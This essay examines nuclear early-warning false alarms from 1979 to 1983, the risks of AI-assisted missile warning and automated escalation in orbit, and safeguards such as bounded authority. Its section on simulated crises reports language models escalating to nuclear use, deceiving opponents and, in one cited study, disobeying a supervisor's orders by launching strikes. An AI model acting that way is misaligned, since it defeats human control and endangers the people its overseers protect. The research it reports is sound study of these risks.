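A leader's estimate of the chance of an attack before an alarm matters as much as the sensors. In a crisis, a leader might put that chance at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, and a single satellite alarm would then raise it to even odds. The satellite evidence is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from a guess about the enemy's intentions.

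Real alarms have followed the same pattern. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted the conferences that warning officers held in 1979 and the first half of 1980. The officers held 3,703 routine conferences about harmless readings or changes to the sensors, and 147 about possible threats to North America. Four events led to the next level, a "threat assessment conference" of more senior officers. None led to the last level, which brings in the president.

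Two of those four events involved real objects. In one, a radar reported a falling rocket body as a missile launch. In the other, the Soviet Union fired four missiles in a training exercise, and one briefly seemed able to reach North America. The other two American conferences involved no missile. A second sensor helps less when the missile is real, because satellites and radars will both detect it and the doubt is about where it is going. According to the Arms Control Association, a weather rocket launched off Norway in 1995 appeared on Russian radars to be the start of an American attack, and President Boris Yeltsin said it led him to activate his mobile nuclear command system.

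### November 1979: test data on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, showed a massive Soviet attack. The data came from a simulation. According to the U.S. Space Force, NORAD had planned to test new warning software by simulating a third world war on an off-line backup system.

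The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), based on declassified documents, reports that the simulated attack passed from the test into the live display and that nobody could explain how. It corrects press reports that blamed someone for loading the wrong training tape. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote to the Air Force's chief of staff that four months of investigation had failed to reproduce the exact fault. It might have been a human error, a computer error or both.

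Officers had very little time, because the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles already in flight, which could arrive within minutes. In a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained to President Carter how officers had exposed the error. Officials at SAC and in the Pentagon received data directly from the satellites and radars as well as from NORAD. Within a minute they noticed that the sensors were working normally and showed no such attack. The threat assessment conference judged the alarm false in less than six minutes, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that NORAD took eight.

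At least ten fighters had already taken off, as had the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that Minuteman missile crews in underground launch centres received a preliminary warning. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated.

The best-known story about this alarm may be about a different one. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, recalled hearing it from Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Brzezinski was woken at three in the morning by a call reporting an attack. He knew the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and he was a minute from calling Carter when he learned that other warning systems showed no attack. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false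 alarms* (2023), Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, links it to an alarm the following June.

### June 1980: a 46-cent chip

NORAD's computers constantly sent a message to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980, a chip worth about 46 cents began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

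On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted. At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, it showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC still ordered its bomber crews to start their engines within about two minutes, because real missiles would have left the aircraft very little time to escape.

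Hart and Goldwater report that officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong, because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and each post saw different ones. At one point the Pentagon's screen showed 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly all landed already, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter. NORAD's commander confirmed that there was no threat. SAC ended its alert 33 minutes after the first false reading.

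The command posts that received the warning all depended on the same equipment at NORAD, so they could not independently confirm it. It helped that the chip failed at random. If it had sent every post the same believable number, the posts would have agreed on the false warning, and only the sensor data would have contradicted it. NORAD could not see the error because its own screens received data by another route and it had no display of what it was sending out.

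The fault returned on 6 June, while NORAD was running the same equipment again to find the cause. The software check added after the first alarm did not catch it, and SAC started its bombers' engines a second time. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with entirely different hardware and software, and took the missile counts out of the routine message. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981) describes a screen that NORAD installed to show what it sent to others. In response to the 1979 fault, NORAD built a separate test centre for $16 million. Despite these repairs, GAO found in 1985 that false events were still occurring.

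Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly and a bomber with its engines running is still many steps from an attack. GAO later testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be true, since a force can react too soon without being about to launch.

A different worry in Podvig's reconstruction is that the procedures kept running after people had stopped believing the alarm. By one official timeline, NORAD judged the data false at 2:40 a.m. Nine minutes later, the Pentagon's duty officer moved the discussion up to a threat assessment conference, which caused an airborne command post in the Pacific to take off. Hart and Goldwater say the officer did this to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds that explanation far too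 generous and asks why nobody stopped the process earlier. He suspects that the officers' checklists gave them no way to say they distrusted the display.

### September 1983: five missiles on a Soviet screen

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the warning bunker south of Moscow. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes a tense period in which the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe and NATO was preparing a military exercise. The usual explanation for the alarm is that the satellites' sensors picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds, and the computer classified this light as rocket exhaust.

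A missile from an American silo would have taken about half an hour to arrive, but Petrov had only a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real. He reported that it was false. He had learned to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack, and the alarm showed only five. He also distrusted the satellites. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) says he had worked on the system's software, and that the system had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. Ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes after the satellites, showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today.

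Petrov's judgment was sound but not conclusive, because a strike intended to kill Soviet leaders might begin with only a few missiles. The radars could give much stronger evidence, but only once any real missiles would have come into view.

Accounts differ on whether a different report from Petrov could have led to a launch. He could not launch missiles himself. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, thought Soviet leaders would have decided to retaliate if told of an attack and given a couple of minutes to respond. Podvig disagrees. The computer had already automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command, and at least three more command centres would have assessed it. Soviet forces also planned to absorb an attack before retaliating. Podvig thinks the General Staff would at most have issued a preliminary command to prepare the forces, and that no missile would have been launched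 before nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet soil.

Podvig's account is more convincing because it rests on how Soviet forces were organized, whereas Blair's depends on how leaders would have behaved when frightened. Petrov probably prevented a dangerous alert rather than a launch. But Podvig accepts that nobody knows what would have followed if Petrov had confirmed the alarm, and Petrov could not have known either.

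### What AI could improve

The designers of the Soviet satellites were proud that computers, not people, assessed the signals. Today's machine learning could do this much better, for example by learning to tell the flicker of a rocket plume from the glint of a cloud. Suppose it cut the satellites' false alarms in the invented example tenfold, to 1 in 10,000 harmless events. The chance that an alarm meant an attack would rise from 1 percent to about 9 percent. Adding a crude but independent second sensor would achieve the same improvement, even if that sensor raised a false alarm for one harmless event in ten.

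AI could also compare data from different sensors faster. In June 1980, a program that checked the missile counts on SAC's screen against the satellite and radar data would have found the mismatch in a second. An ordinary hand-written rule could have done this, but machine-learning software may be more useful where the signals are weak, such as when several satellites and a radar each have a partial view of the same object.

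If one learned model processes satellite and radar data together, a flaw in the model can affect both readings, so the second sensor adds much less protection against false alarms than it appears to. A crew that saw only the combined result also could not make the comparison between sensors that exposed the alarms of 1979 and 1980 as false. Designers can avoid both problems by processing each kind of sensor's data with different software and displaying the results separately.

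### What is hard to test

Engineers can measure how often a program raises false alarms, because harmless events are common. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless events sets off a false alarm, they need about 3,000 in a row without one. At the 1979 rate of conferences, that would take a little under two years. To show with the same confidence that the program detects 99 percent of large nuclear attacks, it would have to detect about 300 in a row. No such attack has happened, so engineers must rely on simulations.

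Even the first test covers only conditions that occur while it is running. The Soviet system had been in service for less than a year when it raised its alarm, and its designers had evidently not prepared it for that angle of sunlight. Training examples from before November 1979 would not have included a simulated war from a test entering the live warning system.

Bayes' rule is also less reassuring when someone causes the errors on purpose. The 91 percent figure assumes that two sensors rarely go wrong together by chance, but an enemy who wants a false alarm will try to fool both at once. An enemy might also want crews to dismiss a real attack. In 1980, after false data had left an "air of confusion" on 3 June, Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers could cope with a real attack that began with such data. AI may make such deception easier. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026),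 in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point to extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate advanced AI systems with carefully chosen inputs.

Officers may also trust a false alarm because it looks plausible. The random 2s looked wrong, and officers still needed half an hour to deal with them. Podvig asks readers to imagine that the screen had shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI program instead. The program might mistakenly report a plausible number of missiles on plausible paths, with a confidence score of 97 percent. Officers prone to automation bias would find that much harder to reject. Calling NORAD might not help, because staff there might not know how the program had reached its answer.

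### New satellites and current uses of AI

Albon reports that the Space Force is preparing to field a new generation of warning satellites. The planned low-orbit network should help with the kind of error Petrov faced. A reflection that dazzles one satellite will seldom reach another viewing the same cloud from a different angle. Satellites that can follow a missile after its engines stop will also give crews more time to check whether it is real.

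Twenty infrared satellites do not provide fully independent warnings, because they all look for heat and a bug could affect every one of them if the same software processes their data. Radar provides a different kind of evidence because it tracks the missile by bouncing radio waves off it. Hart and Goldwater called the combination of infrared and radar a fundamental feature of the American system, and adding more satellites does not replace it.

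There is little public evidence of AI in this work. Edwards mentions tools that help missile-warning operators identify threats, but none that judges whether the country is under attack. Bartley Stewart, the data and AI officer at the command that buys the Space Force's systems, said that AI can speed up responses, reduce mental effort and increase confidence in the data. Greater confidence is an improvement only if the data are reliable.

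Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to build more capable AI could push governments to automate nuclear decisions, despite several states' assurances to the contrary. They think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. They acknowledge that AI might make some decisions more rational, but warn that it could miss things people grasp intuitively. Their argument is about incentives and does not show that any state has handed a nuclear decision to AI.

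### Who gets the time that AI saves

The same software could give leaders longer to think or hurry them into a decision. Satellites can give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of intercontinental missiles, while the older American warning radars gave about 15, according to the National Security Archive. A leader may therefore have to wait 10 to 15 minutes for the radars to confirm a satellite warning. Faster software cannot shorten that wait, because the missiles must first come within radar range. In the invented example, waiting for the radars changes the estimated chance of an attack from 1 percent to either 91 percent or almost zero.

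In a hypothetical attack that would land in 30 minutes, warning crews finish their assessment at minute 7, officers reach the president at minute 12, and any order to retaliate must go out by minute 25. The president has 13 minutes to decide. If software finishes the assessment five minutes sooner, the president has 18 minutes and can ask questions while waiting for radar evidence at about minute 15. But if the rules require a decision within three minutes of the briefing, the president must decide by minute 10 even with the same software, before the radars could detect anything. These times are illustrative, apart from the warning times.

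Missiles from nearby submarines could leave leaders no time to confirm an attack before deciding whether to retaliate. Better software might then save a minute at most. Weapons that could survive the attack would help more, because leaders could wait for confirmation before retaliating. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union sought a similar assurance that it could retaliate after an attack with Perimeter, a semi-automatic system that could pass on launch orders if leaders were out of contact and nuclear weapons had exploded. In principle, this reduced the pressure to act on a satellite's alarm. It also left a few people in a bunker in control of launch orders, with a degree of automation that worried Blair.

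American and Russian leaders still keep the option of retaliating before they have confirmed an attack. As long as they do, officers will be tempted to treat a faster warning as a reason for a faster decision. Hart and Goldwater found nobody in the Pentagon who objected to keeping the job of judging whether the country was under attack separate from that of choosing a response. A program that both assessed the warning and ranked the options for retaliation would remove that separation, so a single false track could shape both the alarm and the advice on how to answer it.

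## How automated forces could escalate a crisis

In 1980, officers at Strategic Air Command who doubted their screens could telephone NORAD and compare what they saw. Two hostile countries cannot check with each other so easily. If both have automated their forces, when one side's software makes a mistake, the other side's software reacts to it. This could cause inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows more violent even though no leader intended it.

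The extreme fear is a "flash war", in which automated forces would start or widen the fighting before anyone in charge had decided to. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and military technology researcher at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, made this fear well known in his book *Army of None* (2018).

### The flash war argument

The argument needs four premises:

1. Opposing systems react to each other, so each side's response changes what the other side detects next.
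2. Nobody has tested the two systems together, because neither country will show the other its software.
3. The exchange runs faster than people can understand and stop it.
4. People cannot undo its effects afterwards.

A harmless case from 2011 shows how two sensible rules can combine badly. Two booksellers on Amazon let software set their prices for a biology book, *The Making of a Fly*. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's, to be slightly cheaper, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Each round raised both prices by about 27 percent, and one copy reached $23.7 million before anyone stepped in. Starting from $50, a price would take about 55 rounds to get that high. The programs changed their prices roughly once a day, so the sellers had weeks to notice, but at one round a second they would have had less than a minute.

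Suppose two countries program their systems to answer any attack with equal force, but each system overestimates the attacks it suffers by 20 percent. Each response is then 1.2 times as strong as the last, and after ten responses the force is 1.2¹⁰, or about six times, its original level. If each system instead answers with only 80 percent of the force it thinks it has suffered, each response is 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 times as strong as the last, and the exchange slowly dies out. Real militaries can't adjust violence on a single scale, and they eventually run out of weapons, but the example shows that a policy of equal response can be unstable when sensors are imperfect.

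The second premise is the hardest to dispute. An armed force can rehearse against a stand-in for the enemy, but it has to guess how the enemy's software behaves. The two sides' systems could also escalate a crisis without either malfunctioning. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a class of AI risks that emerge from how systems combine, even when no single system behaves badly. The third and fourth premises hold only for some actions. A jammer works at once, but its owner can switch it off. A satellite that drifts towards another for a day leaves time to think, but the damage from a collision would be permanent. A flash war needs actions that are both fast and lasting, or fast actions that push people into taking lasting ones.

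### What the 2010 flash crash can teach

The name comes from the stock market. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell to nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 percent, below its previous close. Much of the fall happened within minutes, and prices recovered most of that sudden drop within about 20 minutes.

The two US market regulators published a joint account that September. A mutual fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate equal to 9 percent of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, these firms traded more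 than 27,000 contracts, but their holdings grew by only about 200.

The futures exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, and futures prices steadied when trading resumed. But the pause covered only that exchange, and individual shares kept trading at absurd prices for several more minutes, some at a penny and others at $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

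The crash is evidence for the first three premises, because programs from different owners reacted to each other, nobody had tested them together, and they acted faster than the people watching could respond. Deliberate deception may also have played a part. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large orders he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash, to mislead other traders. He pleaded guilty the next year. Economists disagree about how much he contributed, but an enemy in war would try to feed false signals to the other side's software.

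Markets recovered so quickly because they have protections that war lacks. An exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, but a commander can stop only one side's forces, and stopping alone may look like a way to lose. Exchanges could also cancel the worst trades afterwards, whereas no government can undo a missile strike. Investigators had records from all the firms involved, while each side in a war sees only its own part of the fighting. The five-second pause was also less effective than people often suggest, because trouble continued in the markets it did not cover. A ceasefire between two countries' satellites might similarly fail to stop their ships or hackers.

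In other respects, the comparison overstates the risk of automated escalation. Trading firms let software make thousands of decisions because each one usually risks little money, while commanders usually give weapons much narrower permission. Many military actions are also slow for physical reasons. A drifting satellite cannot take part in a 14-second exchange, but jammers, cyberattacks and weapons already in flight can. The crash is therefore evidence that a flash war is plausible where effects are nearly instant and software has broad authority, but it is much weaker evidence about forces that need hours to move.

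### Why a satellite's purpose is hard to read

In October 2026 the Russian military satellite Kosmos-2612 approached ICEYE-X36, a commercial radar satellite whose operator supplies images to Ukraine. Russia had launched Kosmos-2612 in April with five similar craft, which public catalogues list as satellites for inspecting and servicing other satellites. In May, four of them took up positions near X36. ICEYE moved its satellite, and the Russian satellites manoeuvred again. In early October, Kosmos-2612 was still hundreds of kilometres behind X36. It closed the gap over several days and then withdrew to about 400 kilometres away, according to Fakti's *Russian satellite made dangerously close approach to ICEYE spacecraft*.

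Analysts disagree on how close a Russian military satellite came to a U.S.-Finnish Iceye satellite. The Insider's *Russian military satellite comes within 26 meters of U.S.-Finnish spacecraft* (2026) gives 26 metres, from a monitoring service called Orbital Radar. Aviation Week's *Russian Satellite Maneuvers In Close Proximity of Iceye Satellite* gives less than a kilometre. Antena 3's *Reuters*, a Romanian summary of the news agency's report, gives one to five kilometres, based on data from the tracking company LeoLabs and the Dutch specialist Marco Langbroek. Public orbital data often contain errors of hundreds of metres, so the 26-metre figure is probably too precise. This disagreement matters for automation because a satellite programmed to move whenever something came within a kilometre would have moved or stayed put depending on which data it used.

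The purpose of the satellite's approach to X36 is even less certain. Greg Gillinger, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, thinks it was a rehearsal for an attack, because the satellite did not need to come so close to jam X36 or gather intelligence. Major General Michael Traut, who commands Germany's space forces, said such approaches could be used for inspection, surveillance or jamming, and that the ability to make them does not prove Russia is preparing an attack. General Douglas Schiess, the head of the US Space Force, treated the approach as a message that Russia has the capability, according to MeriTalk's *Space Force Chief Keeps Orbital Weapons Details Under Wraps*. All three could be partly right, because a spacecraft must match a satellite's orbit and close in whether it is going to inspect the satellite or ram it.

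An attack on a satellite can also be misread when the satellite serves both nuclear and conventional missions. The US satellites that tracked Iran's missile barrages for regional commanders also watch for a nuclear attack on the United States. An enemy in a regional war might jam them only to protect its short-range missiles, but American leaders might mistake the jamming for the start of a nuclear strike. Some US communications satellites also carry orders for both nuclear and conventional forces. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this mixing "entanglement". In its 2018 nuclear policy, the US government said that it might consider using nuclear weapons after a non-nuclear attack on its warning systems.

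Connecting forces more closely could further mix conventional and nuclear systems. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that one of the five lines of effort in the Pentagon's strategy for linking its forces is to integrate nuclear command and communications. This has practical advantages, but an attacker who wanted to disrupt only the conventional side of such a network would find it harder to avoid the nuclear side.

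### The American weapons in orbit

On 14 September 2026, Troy Meink, the US Air Force secretary, announced that the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons" that could defend its forces. *Meink Reveals Space Force Has On-Orbit Space Control Weapons* (Albon, 2026) calls this the Pentagon's most direct acknowledgement yet that it operates offensive capabilities in space.

Meink left out almost everything an opponent would need to predict how the weapons would behave. He refused to say what kind of weapons they were or whether they had been tested, and did not give their number or launch dates, according to Stassis (2026) in *US Air Force secretary reveals deployment of on-orbit space control weapons*. A US statement quoted in CBS News' *U.S. confirms for the first time that it has deployed weapons* said only that space control uses "kinetic and non-kinetic means" for offensive and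 defensive purposes. It is also unclear whether a person must approve each use, or what the weapons would do if they lost contact with the ground.

Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation suspects that the U.S. weapons in orbit are jammers, which create no debris and which she says Russia and China also have (Smith, 2026, *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons*). Clayton Swope of CSIS describes a wider range of possibilities, from jammers to satellites that hunt and destroy others (The Week, *The weapons put in space by US*). Schiess still would not give details in November. On 1 December President Trump told reporters, "We test weapons in space", but did not explain what he meant (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test*).

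Meink said that giving further details would defeat the purpose of deterrence. This is partly reasonable, because an opponent who knew how a weapon worked could prepare for it. But secrecy also means Russian and Chinese officers cannot tell which American satellites are armed. If they write rules for their own software, they have reason to assume that any satellite with a secret payload might be armed.

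China's foreign ministry warned against turning space into a battlefield, and the Kremlin called for space to be "free of any weapons". When reporters asked whether China had put weapons in orbit itself, the ministry's spokesman urged the United States to stop preparing for war in space. In the answer printed in Global Times' *US-claimed deployment of orbital weapons ‘exposes space hegemony’* (2026), he neither confirmed nor denied that China had done so.

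Both countries have demonstrated ways to attack satellites. China destroyed one of its own with a ground-launched missile in 2007, and its spacecraft have latched onto other Chinese satellites and moved them to different orbits. Russia destroyed a satellite in a test in November 2021. Mint's *Is the orbit next battlefield?* reports that in November 2026 German media, citing Western intelligence, said Russia was preparing to launch a nuclear-armed satellite called Sputnik-S. Russia has not commented, and this remains an intelligence claim.

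China's test in October 2026 shows how one event can support different readings. In The Straits Times' *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say*, a Reuters source described a system for attacking satellites. In the Shiyan-33 report mentioned earlier, three unnamed sources described a shot at a missile launched from Earth, apparently in the same test. Both descriptions may be accurate, because an interceptor that can hit a missile in space can probably hit a satellite. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not aware of the test.

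American space-based interceptors would be just as ambiguous. Samson and West (2026), in *Hubble, bubble, toil, and trouble*, argue that rivals might feel pressed to strike first, before a network of these interceptors could neutralize their nuclear missiles. This risk is greatest if the network looks like it might work. A rival that believes the many technical objections to boost-phase defence has less reason to fear the network, though few governments would rely on those objections when their nuclear forces are at stake.

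### An accidental escalation in orbit

Suppose countries A and B are in a crisis over an island, and neither has fired a shot. B sends an inspection satellite towards one of A's missile-warning satellites in geostationary orbit to find out whether A has changed anything. The inspection satellite drifts one degree a day, or about 31 kilometres an hour.

A has authorized its satellite in advance to move if an unannounced object comes within 50 kilometres, so the satellite fires its thrusters. B's software, trained partly on records of A's exercises, has learned that A moves valuable satellites out of danger before it attacks. The software labels the manoeuvre as preparation for war, and a jammer responds automatically under a rule that B's commanders approved months earlier. A's warning centre loses the satellite's data in the middle of a crisis, and its officers know that a country planning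 a nuclear attack might begin by blinding them.

| Step | Time for a person to intervene | How speculative it is |
|---|---|---|
| B's satellite approaches | About 33 hours from 1,000 km away | Similar approaches have happened |
| A's satellite moves by itself | About 100 minutes from 50 km away | Civil satellites already avoid collisions automatically, but no public evidence shows a warning satellite doing this against a suspected attacker |
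| B's software labels the move as preparation | Hours, if a person reviews the label | Speculative, though software already looks for unusual manoeuvres |
| B's jammer responds | Less than a second if automatic | Very speculative, since no state is known to have given software this permission |
| A loses warning data and decides what it means | Minutes to hours | Jamming is real, but how leaders would react to it is a guess |

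Most of this scenario is slow. At the second step, A's operators have about 100 minutes before the inspector could arrive, and a satellite in geostationary orbit stays in contact with its ground station, so they have little need to let the satellite move by itself. They could also announce the move first. B's analysts could treat the label as one piece of evidence and wait to see what A's other forces do. Only the jamming is too fast to stop, because B removed the need for human approval in advance. Requiring approval there would do B little harm, since A's satellite would still be there an hour later.

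The last step matters most because it removes a check on false alarms. In the previous section's invented numbers, a leader who first put the chance of attack at 1 in 1,000 would raise that estimate to about 1 in 2 after one radar alarm. If working satellites then showed no launch, the estimate would fall almost to zero. With the satellites jammed, the leader would have to wait for other evidence or decide without it. An ordinary radar fault that would cause a six-minute conference in calm times could then be very dangerous.

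A chain of five steps sounds more likely in a story than it is. Suppose each of the last four steps has a 1 in 10 chance of following the one before it. Then only one approach in 10,000 would blind a warning satellite, and with 100 approaches a year, the annual risk would be about 1 percent. But the steps are not independent, because a crisis makes people suspicious and leads them to loosen several rules at once. If each of those four steps had a 1 in 2 chance instead, one approach in 16 would blind a satellite. Peacetime averages are therefore a poor guide to the risk in a crisis.

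Ordinary if-then rules could produce every one of these steps without AI. Machine learning adds a difficulty at the third step, because B's engineers might not know which feature of A's manoeuvre led to the label, and A could hardly predict it. The Kosmos-2612 episode is somewhat reassuring, because ICEYE moved its satellite, the Russian satellites responded, and the two sides went through another approach months later without anyone attacking. As far as is publicly known, people were making the decisions.

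### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can't rehearse a crisis like this with both sides' real forces, so they have let language models play the governments. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, by Rivera and colleagues (2024), is the best-known early study. In each game, the same model played all eight fictional countries over 14 simulated days. The models chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack, and another program described the consequences. The games began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack, and the researchers ran each setting ten times.

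All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and in ways the researchers could not predict. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most of the models occasionally chose serious violence or nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on people's ratings of its answers, escalated the most. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. But Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar dangers in 12 newer models. Better reasoning did not remove the problem, and some of the models disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes.

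Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested whether simple changes could make an off-the-shelf language model escalate less. They reused the neutral version of the 2024 game with one small model, Mistral-7B, which they chose because it had little safety training and should be hard to restrain. Each action had a score, from −2 for a step such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. They varied the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, or added a short instruction, and ran ten games for each version.

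| Version | Average escalation score per country | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | |
| Added 50-word summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Model first writes a plan that balances goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Model first writes about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

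Either the lowest temperature setting or the de-escalation instruction reduced violent actions by more than 80 percent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results do support a narrower claim, that careless settings partly caused the model's behaviour in the earlier games. An armed force that buys a language model should test the settings and instructions as well as the model.

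But the improvement is less reassuring about rare disasters. In the original version, countries made an average of 0.08 nuclear attacks each per game, or about six attacks in total over ten games. The de-escalation instruction cut this to zero, but ten games are too few to show that the true risk is low. If one game in four still led to nuclear use, there would be about a 6 percent chance of seeing none in ten games. Scores also rose during the game even in the calmer versions. The study did not measure whether countries achieved their goals, so a model that gave in to every demand would have looked excellent.

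Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, used much more capable models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises over a total of 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, sent a public signal and chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Random accidents could make an action more violent than the model had chosen.

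At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose to give way to its opponent. They also tried to deceive each other and reasoned at length about what the other side believed. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated much more readily near the announced end of a game.

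That last result is relevant to decisions under time pressure, but it has another possible explanation. A final gamble can make sense to a player who knows that the game ends after that turn, whereas real leaders expect to live with the consequences. Payne's tournament also had no human teams playing the same crises, so it cannot show that people would have been more careful.

These simulations are useful evidence about the advice language models might give planners in a crisis. A model's suggestions may be more aggressive than a planner expects, and may depend heavily on which model is used. Elbaum and Panter describe a study by Jensen and colleagues that tested seven models on 400 scenarios. One small Llama model escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. An armed force could run similar tests before buying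 a model and after each update.

Wargames played by language models are weak evidence about a flash war. No state is publicly known to let a language model decide to use nuclear weapons, and software such as Maven gives its recommendations to people. The models in the games also take turns, often a simulated day at a time. Scharre's argument depends on exchanges that are too fast for people, which these games don't test. In the orbital scenario, those exchanges would come from sensors, fixed rules and small classifiers rather than language models.

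### How automation could calm a crisis

People escalate crises too. The crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner partly because stress led them to misread correct data, and software does not feel stress. Elbaum and Panter note that this is also a drawback, because leaders in a crisis often need to imagine how an opponent feels or to slow events down. However, a tired officer may be worse at both than a calm one with good software.

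Some automated defences absorb an attack without retaliating. A satellite that changes frequency when someone jams it keeps working and gives the attacker nothing new to fear. In the example of the two countries that answer force with force, this counts as a response of zero, so the exchange stops. Spare satellites have a similar effect. ICEYE said after the Russian approach that its network could withstand interference with individual satellites. If country A in the orbital scenario had several other warning satellites watching the same area, it could lose the data from one and still monitor that area.

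Losing a machine can also be easier to tolerate than losing people. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large US surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump prepared air strikes, then called them off. He said they might have killed 150 people, which was out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. Losing a crewed plane would probably have made restraint much harder. Satellites have no crews either, but a warning satellite may matter so much to nuclear security that the lack of a crew would make its loss little easier to tolerate.

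Programmers can also write restraint into the rules. They could program a system never to fire first, to require two independent kinds of evidence, or to stop when it loses contact with its operators. Unlike a frightened crew, the software would apply these rules the same way every time. But a rule such as "never fire first" works only if the system correctly detects who fired. A system that mistakes a broken thruster for an attack will fire first while appearing to follow the rule. The rule would also do little to reassure an opponent, who could not check the code.

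Critics of restraint can point to real cases where waiting sometimes causes problems. In December 2023, drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 nights in a row. The base detected them but could not determine their purpose, and nobody had the authority to act. Gopalaswamy and Dant count this as a failure of decision-making, and the base's inability to respond was a problem. But an automatic defence might have shot at aircraft over American territory without anyone knowing who owned them or why they were there, so better identification would have helped far more than a faster shot.

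Automation can also give people more time to respond. If an automated system gave early notice of the inspection satellite's approach, A's diplomats could ask about it while it was still 1,000 kilometres away, perhaps over a crisis hotline. The same technology that could set off the jammer could therefore make jamming unnecessary, which is probably the strongest argument against treating all automation as dangerous.

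## Limits that can be built into the systems

A rule such as "never fire first" helps only if something enforces it even when the rest of the software is wrong. Engineers can narrow what a machine is allowed to do, let a simpler program overrule it, choose what it does when it loses contact, and make it try harmless steps before harmful ones. Each safeguard addresses a different failure, and each somewhat slows the system or reduces its capability.

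### Limits on place, time, target and shots

Bounded authority is permission to act only in stated circumstances. A small program checks each command against a list of limits before it reaches a weapon, and blocks any command that breaks one. Part of the check can be built into hardware, such as a circuit that requires a fresh code before it releases a projectile, so that a fault in the main software can't bypass it.

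| Limit | Failure it contains | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Place: only objects inside a set region | An attack somewhere the commander never considered | Threats outside the region get through |
| Duration: permission ends after 30 minutes | Old permission applied to a new situation | An attack in minute 31 meets no defence |
| Target type: only missiles with burning engines | An attack on the wrong kind of object | An unfamiliar weapon may not match |
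| Number of shots: at most four | One mistake repeated many times | The fifth missile gets through |

A clock can enforce a time limit, and a counter can cap the number of shots, even if the AI has badly misread the situation. A limit on target type is weaker because it often depends on the same software it is supposed to restrain. If the software mistakes a satellite launcher for a missile, a rule to fire only at missiles will allow the shot. The counter won't prevent that mistake, but it will limit how many times the software can repeat it.

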